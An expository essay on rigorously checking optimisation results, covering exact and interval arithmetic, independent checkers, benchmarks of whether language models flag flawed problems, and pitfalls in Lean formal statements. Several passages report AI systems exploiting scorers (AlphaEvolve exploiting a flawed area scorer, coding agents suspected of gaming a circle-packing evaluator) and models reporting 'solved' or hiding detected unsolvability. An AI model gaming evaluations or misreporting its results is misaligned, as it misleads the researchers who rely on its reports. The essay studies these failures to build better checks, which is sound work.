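A program that uses whole numbers or fractions can test equality without a tolerance. The squared distances from (0, 0) to (10⁸, 0) and (10⁸, 1) are 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 1. Double-precision arithmetic stores both as 10¹⁶, but exact arithmetic distinguishes them. Comparing squared distances also avoids square roots, so a program can easily check whether every vertex of a polygon with rational coordinates has four other vertices at the same distance from it.

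However, restricting coordinates to rational numbers can exclude solutions. Georgiev and colleagues looked for points and lines with as many incidences as possible, where an incidence is a point lying on a line. To decide incidences exactly, they required the points to have whole-number coordinates and the lines to have rational slopes and intercepts. This made their search less general, because certain arrangements can't be drawn on such a grid.

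For other numbers, interval arithmetic computes ranges that are sure to contain them, which is enough to prove strict inequalities. If the range for a side length is 0.0099 to 0.0101, the two corners are distinct, and if the range for a score lies entirely above the old record, the score beats the record. But interval arithmetic can't prove that two numbers are equal, because a range for their difference that contains 0 also contains small nonzero numbers.

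We can use the interval Newton method to prove that an equation has an exact solution. Take f(x) = x² − 2 on the interval from 1.41 to 1.42. At the midpoint 1.415, f is 0.002225, and the slope of f over the interval lies between 2.82 and 2.84. Dividing 0.002225 by each possible slope and subtracting the result from 1.415 gives the range from 1.414210 to 1.414217, after rounding outward. Because this range lies inside the starting interval, a theorem guarantees that the starting interval contains exactly one root.

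A small error alone does not prove that a root exists. For example, x² + 10⁻¹² is only 10⁻¹² at x = 0, but it has no real root. The interval Newton method does not confirm a root there, because the slope near 0 ranges from negative to positive, and dividing by a range that contains zero gives no useful bound.

The method extends to many equations if there are as many unknowns as equations and the equations are sufficiently independent. For the seven cylinders, we could fix one of the 22 parameters and try the method on the other 21. Georgiev and colleagues consider a loss of 10⁻²³ close enough for techniques like those in the earlier work to turn the approximate arrangement into a rigorous proof. Requiring every vertex of a polygon to have four other vertices equidistant from it gives more equations than unknowns, so this method wouldn't be enough. We would first have to use symmetry to remove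 the surplus equations, or find exact coordinates.

### The final check

The final checker runs separately from the search and should not accept a score supplied with the candidate. In a circle-packing example, *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* lets the evolving program choose only the centres of equal circles in a square. The harness computes the largest radius that fits, so the circles can't overlap, and the radius is 0 if two centres coincide.

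For a geometric object, the checker can proceed as follows:

1. Read the coordinates as exact decimals or fractions, before any rounding.
2. Test every stated condition separately, including the number of points and their distinctness, and report each result.
3. Recompute the score in exact or interval arithmetic.
4. Compute and print the margin.
5. Compare the score with the known supremum, or with any proven bound.

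Suppose someone submits the pentagon with corners (0, 0), (99, 0), (100, 1), (99, 2) and (0, 1) for the distance problem. The corners are distinct. To test convexity, we compute the cross product of each side with the next, which is positive for a left turn. The five values are 99, 2, 100, 99 and 99, so every turn is to the left. A pentagram also makes five left turns, so the checker must also confirm that the path goes around only once, as it does here.

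The score lies between 2.98198 and 2.98199, and the smallest distance is about 0.01 of the largest. The pentagon is therefore admissible, with a score just below the supremum of 3. Printing the margin next to the score shows that the pentagon is close to collapse, whereas someone who saw only the score might mistake it for a candidate optimum.

Comparing scores with a known bound can also expose a faulty scorer. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to rediscover the smallest possible share of triangles in a large graph, given the share of vertex pairs joined by an edge. Razborov had already found the exact curve. Each graph AlphaEvolve proposed gave one point on or above the curve, and the scorer connected these points with straight lines and measured the area below them. The score was soon better than the proven optimum.

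The straight lines were wrong because parts of the true curve bulge above them. If half of all pairs are joined, a graph can have no triangles. If two thirds are joined, at least 22.2% of all triples are triangles. Halfway between these two densities, the straight line gives 11.1%, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 11.9%, so no graph reaches the point on the line. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs to exploit the gaps between the lines and the curve.

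Georgiev and colleagues fixed the scorer using the facts that the curve never falls and its slope never exceeds 3. From each proposed point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve lies below these lines, so the new score could only overestimate the area, and the search converged to the correct curve. If the optimum had been unknown, researchers might have mistaken the first scorer's result for a discovery.

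Another useful test is to move the object and check it again. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* scores candidates after several random symmetry operations, such as relabelling the points of a graph, and usually keeps the worst result or one close to it. Polygons can be rotated. The octagon with ε = 10⁻⁸ scores a perfect 0 when its clusters are at the left and right, but after a rotation by 30° its computed distances will typically differ by about 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing this difference by s² gives a score of around 10. A genuine solution with longer sides would score almost the same before and after the rotation.

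### Whole-number candidates in RadonBench

Collapse is harder to hide if the coordinates have to be whole numbers, because distinct points are then at least 1 apart. *RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) compares five search methods on a problem of this kind. The goal is to find a set of points with whole-number coordinates that we can't split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point with whole-number coordinates. Such a set is called *Radon-free*. In three dimensions, Radon-free sets of 10 points are known, but it is an open question whether one with 11 points exists. In four dimensions, sets of 20 points are known, and the target is 21.

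For the method that evolves programs, the evaluator first checks that each candidate has the right shape and contains only finite whole numbers, with no point repeated. The test for repeats catches a program that takes a known set of 10 points and lists one of them twice to return 11 entries. The evaluator then recomputes whether the points are in convex position and counts the shared whole-number points that some split produces. A candidate succeeds only if it has the target size, is in convex position and has a count of exactly 0.

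Xu and colleagues apply this success test to all five methods and recheck every retained set of coordinates with the reference evaluator. They also never combine figures from different candidates, since a report could otherwise pair the count of one set with the size of another. A careless log could similarly pair the best score of one polygon with the best margin of another.

None of the methods reached a count of 0. Local search and program evolution found the best sets of 11 and 21 points, which had a count of 1. A count of 1 is clearly a failure, whereas in a problem with real coordinates a near miss might have an error of 10⁻¹² and be mistaken for a success.

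Near misses can still guide the search. In the program-evolution runs, a convex set of the target size with count k scores 1 if k is 0 and 0.50 + 0.49/(1 + k) if k is positive. Reducing the count from 2 to 1 therefore raises the score from 0.663 to 0.745, which is well below the score of 1 for a success.

Even with whole-number coordinates, part of the check can be inexact. The evaluator uses Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, to decide whether a split through a given point exists. Such solvers normally work with floating-point numbers and small tolerances, so a reported count of 0 would be worth rechecking in exact arithmetic.

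### A second agent as reviewer

A program might also score well by returning stored answers or interfering with the scorer, which no calculation on the final coordinates is designed to catch. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) therefore add a second AI agent that reads each candidate's code after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. The search doesn't build on candidates that this agent flags.

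The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. When the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote them, the reviewer flagged none. Each figure is the average share of candidates suspected of exploits over two runs, and the exploits were not proven.

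Without the review, runs with the larger model had reported scores above 10¹⁰. A short calculation rules these out. The 26 circles have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of the radii is at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.877. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 in these runs, and the best remaining score was 2.63599.

With the review, the best score was also 2.63599 without the database and slightly lower with the database, so the reviewer didn't improve the final result in this small experiment. But an upper bound can't replace the reviewer, because an exploit that claimed 2.64 would beat the best score and still be below the bound of 2.877. The checker would have to recompute every distance between the circles to reject it.

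A second agent acting as reviewer can't replace that calculation either, because the program that produces the collapsed octagon may simply minimise the error it was given, with nothing in the code that looks like an exploit. To judge such a candidate, the reviewer needs the checker's output, including the margin.

### Valid objects with tiny margins

Strict checking can also go wrong in the other direction, by rejecting valid objects that are close to degenerate. The points (0, 0), (10⁸, 10⁸ − 1) and (10⁸ + 1, 10⁸) form a triangle. Twice its area is

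10⁸ × 10⁸ − (10⁸ − 1)(10⁸ + 1) = 1,

so the area is 1/2 and the points aren't on a line. But the height is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the longest side. A checker that requires a ratio of at least 10⁻⁹ rejects this triangle, although the problem may ask only for nonzero area.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In double-precision arithmetic, both products round to 10¹⁶, so the computed area is 0. It is also 0 for the points (0, 0), (10⁸, 10⁸) and (2 × 10⁸, 2 × 10⁸), which do lie on a line. No threshold on the computed area can therefore accept the first three points and reject these three. Calculating in whole numbers classifies both sets correctly.

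This calculation is an exact certificate, a proof that the checker can verify without repeating the search. Certificates are also possible for many irrational coordinates. For example, an equilateral triangle of side 1 can have corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, √3/2), whose coordinates all have the form a + b√3 with rational a and b. Two such numbers are equal only if their a's and b's agree, so a program can test equality exactly. For coordinates without a convenient formula, a successful interval Newton calculation can serve as the certificate.

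If interval arithmetic can't decide a strict inequality, the checker should answer "undecided" and try again with more digits. When the inequality holds, enough digits will prove it. When the two sides are exactly equal, the interval for their difference will contain 0 however many digits we use, and only an exact argument can show that the inequality fails.

A scorer can still use a threshold, since a search can succeed even if it discards a few valid candidates. But if whoever poses the problem wants answers with a minimum margin, the problem should state it as a separation constraint, so that those who submit answers can see it. Without that constraint, the checker has to accept both the triangle with area 1/2 and any valid polygon with nearly merged corners, and give each its actual score.

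## Putting the question to a language model or a proof checker

A scorer for polygons can only return numbers, but a language model can also answer that no best polygon exists, and a proof checker can verify a proof of that. The results from both the model and the checker depend heavily on how we state the question.

### Three wordings of the pentagon problem

Take convex pentagons with perimeter 1 again, scored by the sum of the distances between all pairs of corners.

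If the prompt is "Find the maximum score", the correct answer is that there is no maximum, because every pentagon scores less than 3 and some come as close to 3 as we like. Likely wrong answers are 2.618, from assuming that the regular pentagon is best, and something like 2.996, from a numerical search. A bare "3" is harder to judge, because the model may have correctly identified the limit or wrongly treated 3 as a score that some pentagon reaches. A grader that only compares the final number with a stored answer of 3 accepts both and rejects "there is no maximum", the only fully correct reply.

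A language model can be asked to "find the supremum of the score and determine whether any pentagon attains it." A correct answer contains the number 3, a proof that every pentagon scores less (five triangle inequalities are enough), and a family of pentagons whose scores approach 3. A model may get the number right but claim that a segment covered twice attains it. It may also leave out the family, in which case it has shown only that 3 is an upper bound.

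*"Find the pentagon with the highest score among those whose corners are all at least 0.05 apart."* The answer to this request should be a pentagon. A good one has corners (0, −25), (424, −37), (458, 0), (424, 37) and (0, 25), with all lengths divided by the perimeter of about 998.84. Its smallest distance is then 0.05006 and its score is 2.8505. A checker can confirm the distances and the score, but it can't confirm that no allowed pentagon scores higher, because the triangle inequalities only give an upper bound of 3. Likely wrong answers are the regular pentagon, the flat pentagon with score 2.8, and a good pentagon whose smallest distance is 0.04999 because the model rounded the coordinates. The request should also allow angles of 180° to guarantee that a best pentagon exists.

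The second wording is the safest default because it works whether or not an optimum exists, and so gives no hint.

### Do models notice a flawed question?

The first wording contains a false assumption, so we need to know how often models object to such questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soohak* with 99 mathematics problems that had unintentional flaws. Contributors had submitted the problems for a benchmark of new mathematics questions, and the organisers had rejected them for contradictions, missing assumptions or non-unique answers. A model got credit only for explaining what was wrong, and none for giving a definite answer or for declining without discussing the mathematics.

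Each model tried every problem three times. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses, with the benchmark's 340 hard but valid problems for comparison.

| Model | Flawed problems | Valid problems |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 26.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 41.1 | 18.8 |
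| Grok-4.1-Fast | 35.4 | 18.4 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 27.6 | 5.7 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 8.0 |

More computation helped with the valid problems but not reliably with the flawed ones. GPT-OSS-120B solved 18.5% of the valid problems at least once in three attempts. This rose to 26.5% with more reasoning effort and then to 29.7% with a larger token budget. On the flawed problems, the corresponding figures were 60.6%, 52.5% and 55.6%. The initial drop was only eight problems, so it is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm. With a larger budget, Qwen3-235B succeeded on four more flawed problems, but its success rate was still only 9%.

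None of this shows how models handle an unattained optimum. The paper prints none of the 99 problems, and it doesn't list unattained optima among their flaws. I expect this flaw to be harder to notice than a contradiction, because there is an obvious number to give as the maximum, and a model can arrive at 3 without checking whether any pentagon attains it.

Newer models do much better on at least one kind of flaw. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by a single change, such as a load above the beam's collapse load. The prompt didn't warn about flaws, but the models had to report "solved" or "cannot solve" in every reply. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Skill at solving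 valid problems doesn't guarantee that a model will reject impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, gave 90 replies to impossible problems, and 12 of those replies did not reject the problem. All 12 described the flaw, but 11 went on to solve a corrected problem and reported "solved". In one case, a gauge showed that the end of a beam had moved down, although the other data implied that it lifts off. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and returned the numbers for a beam that lifts. Similarly, a model could explain why no pentagon scores 3 and then enter 3 as the maximum. That is fine for someone who reads the explanation, but a program that reads only the final field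 will record 3 as the maximum.

The options in that field strongly affect the results. Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a run with the old options at about the same time. It had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs with the old options, so a single run is weak evidence. Opus 4.8 rejected 30 instead of 9, but it also solved fewer of the valid problems, 19 instead of 24. Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

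*More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) found a similar effect in six smaller open models, on problems with missing or contradictory information. Every model called problems unsolvable much more often when given permission to do so. In the two models adapted to French or Greek, permission also led to many more false objections in that language. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether a problem is solvable. On unsolvable English problems, Gemma-4-31B's written verdict agreed with the classifier 27% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 76% of the time with permission. This suggests that part of the failure is that models detect that a problem is unsolvable but don't report it.

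None of these tests includes unattained optima among its flaws. Another test, in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), uses a language model to insert contradictions into solvable problems. But pairs like those of Yang and Wang would be easy to write for optima. For example, we could ask for the pentagon of largest perimeter in a disc of radius 1, first allowing the sides to cross and then forbidding it. The pentagram is the answer when sides may cross, but no pentagon attains the optimum when they may not. A model that objects to both questions isn't checking whether the optimum is attained.

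### Greatest element or least upper bound

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. Most definitions come from a shared library, *mathlib*.

Mathlib has separate definitions for a maximum and a supremum. For a set S of real numbers:

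- `IsGreatest S a` means that a belongs to S and no element of S is larger than a.
- `IsLUB S a` means that no element of S is larger than a, and that every number with this property is at least a.

The pentagon problem looks like this in both forms:

```lean
import Mathlib

abbrev Plane := EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)

-- c lies strictly to the left of the line from a to b
def Left (a b c : Plane) : Prop :=
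  (b 1 - a 1) * (c 0 - a 0) < (b 0 - a 0) * (c 1 - a 1)

def Admissible (v : Fin 5 → Plane) : Prop :=
  (∀ i j : Fin 5, j ≠ i → j ≠ i + 1 → Left (v i) (v (i + 1)) (v j)) ∧
  ∑ i, dist (v i) (v (i + 1)) = 1

def scores : Set ℝ :=
  {s | ∃ v, Admissible v ∧
    s = ∑ i, (dist (v i) (v (i + 1)) + dist (v i) (v (i + 2)))}

theorem pentagon_max : IsGreatest scores 3 := sorry  -- false
theorem pentagon_sup : IsLUB scores 3 := sorry       -- true
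```

The type `Fin 5` numbers the corners from 0 to 4 and wraps around, so corner 4 + 1 is corner 0. The first condition puts the other three corners strictly to the left of each side, which makes the pentagon convex. The word `sorry` stands for a missing proof. Only the second theorem can be proved, because 3 is not in the set of scores. A full formal answer would also include a proof of `3 ∉ scores`.

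A small mistake in the definitions can reverse this. Mathlib's built-in distance on `ℝ × ℝ`, the type of pairs of real numbers that looks like the natural choice for the plane, is the larger of the two coordinate differences, not the Euclidean distance. Under that distance, the convex pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, −2), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (2, 2) has perimeter 8, and the ten distances between its corners add up to 24. Dividing the coordinates by 8 gives an admissible pentagon with a score of exactly 3. The triangle inequality still rules out a higher score, so `pentagon_max` would be true and the kernel would accept a proof that a best pentagon exists.

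*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, explains how to ask for the smallest natural number with some property. The statement leaves a blank for the number and claims that this number is the least element of a set, and the solver has to supply both the number and the proof. This works for natural numbers because every nonempty set of them has a least element, but a nonempty set of real numbers may have no least or greatest element. If we copy the pattern here with `IsGreatest scores`, no number can correctly fill the blank. Disproving the claim for 3 rules out only 3, so a full answer requires a proof that the set has no greatest element. *FormalRx* (2026) includes a general instruction to use `IsLeast` or `IsGreatest` rather than bare inequalities, which for this problem would produce the false `IsGreatest` claim.

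With `IsLUB scores`, the right number for the blank is 3. But a solver can also enter `sSup scores`, mathlib's expression for the supremum of the scores, and then only has to prove that the set is nonempty and bounded above. Lean accepts this answer even though it doesn't give the supremum's value. *Formal Conjectures* points out that mathematicians, or AI systems that can reason about mathematics, still have to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

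### The supremum of an unbounded set is 0

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input. Mathlib therefore sets `sSup S` to 0 if S is a set of real numbers that is empty or has no upper bound, and treats infima the same way. So one can prove in Lean that the infimum of x³ − 3x over the real numbers is 0, although the function has no lower bound. The infimum of y² + (yz − 1)² is also 0 in Lean, and this value is correct. The statement `sSup scores = 3` is safe because 3 can't be the default value.

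The default can also enter through the notation. If we write the lowest pentagon score as `⨅ v, ⨅ (_ : Admissible v), score v`, where `score v` is the sum of the ten distances, the inner infimum ranges over proofs that v is admissible. An inadmissible v has no such proof, so its inner infimum is over an empty set and equals 0, which makes the whole expression 0 instead of 2. The same notation for the supremum gives the correct value of 3, since adding a 0 can't raise it, so testing only the supremum would not reveal the error.

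Default values have caused errors in published benchmarks. *Maestro* (2026) gives an example from a Putnam problem, which is to prove that if a power series f has coefficients that are all 0 or 1, and f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version contained `f 1/2`, which means f(1)/2. The series diverges at 1, so Lean gives its sum as 0, and the statement to be proved becomes "0 is irrational". *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) lists such "junk values" in a prompt for checking formal statements. For suprema, we can avoid the default value by using the extended real numbers, in which a set with no upper bound has supremum ∞. *Formal Conjectures* does this for an Erdős problem that asks whether a limit superior is infinite.

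### Theorems about a pentagon that doesn't exist

No pentagon attains the highest possible score, so Lean will accept a proof that any pentagon with that score has five equal sides, and also a proof that its sides are unequal. Both theorems are *vacuous* because no pentagon satisfies their hypothesis, and anything follows from a contradiction. This mistake is easy to make with an unattained optimum, because "let P be the best pentagon" seems only to name a pentagon but also assumes that a best one exists.

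*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a vacuous statement that got into CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word with a given minimal period. The formal version also required that the word not repeat with period 0, but shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so no word qualifies. A model derived a contradiction from the hypotheses and so proved the theorem without using any combinatorics.

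The usual way to avoid a vacuous theorem is to prove first that something satisfies its hypotheses. For the best pentagon this means proving `∃ a, IsGreatest scores a`, and the attempt will fail. Larger projects carry the same risk when they assume published results. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) warns that its main Lean theorems would be vacuous if one of the assumed results were false as formalised. During the project, one published statement turned out to be wrong, although its translation was correct. The researchers then proved the assumed results in Lean one at a time.

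### Open problems solved by misstatement

A misstated open problem can have a trivial solution. Erdős Problem 918 asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. One condition is that every subgraph of a given infinite size needs at most ℵ₀ colours (ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number) to give neighbouring vertices different colours. A draft formal statement required exactly ℵ₀ colours, because one of Erdős's papers and the website that lists his problems had left out "at most". According to *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped reveal the omission.

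Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a small fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. The original wording put no upper limit on that excess, so we can solve the problem trivially by taking b = n, which makes the two products equal, and choosing a as large as we like. The corrected statement limits the excess to a larger multiple of log n.

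The best-known case is less clear-cut. In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. Alexeev, who started the run, explains in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that Erdős and three co-authors posed the conjecture in 1996. Erdős later published a restatement with different hypotheses, and Aristotle correctly proved that version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, wrote in the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025) that the solution is at the level of competition problems and appears to tell us nothing about the harder original. He suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the later version, but called this speculation.

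A mistake in a formal statement can also lead to a false disproof. Problem 480 already had a solution when Alexeev tried to formalise it, but the Lean statement had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this mistake and on mathlib's default values.

Errors like these are common. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 of them, and an audit of 100 statements in one of its test sets found 14 that didn't match their sources. Four of the 14 were unprovable as stated, and three were weaker than intended. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight targets from the collection, two of which needed corrections first.

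One of the maintainers' main checks is to run provers on both a statement and its negation, then inspect the results. For a problem that asks for a maximum, the negation to try is that no maximum exists, which for the pentagons is written `¬ ∃ a, IsGreatest scores a`.
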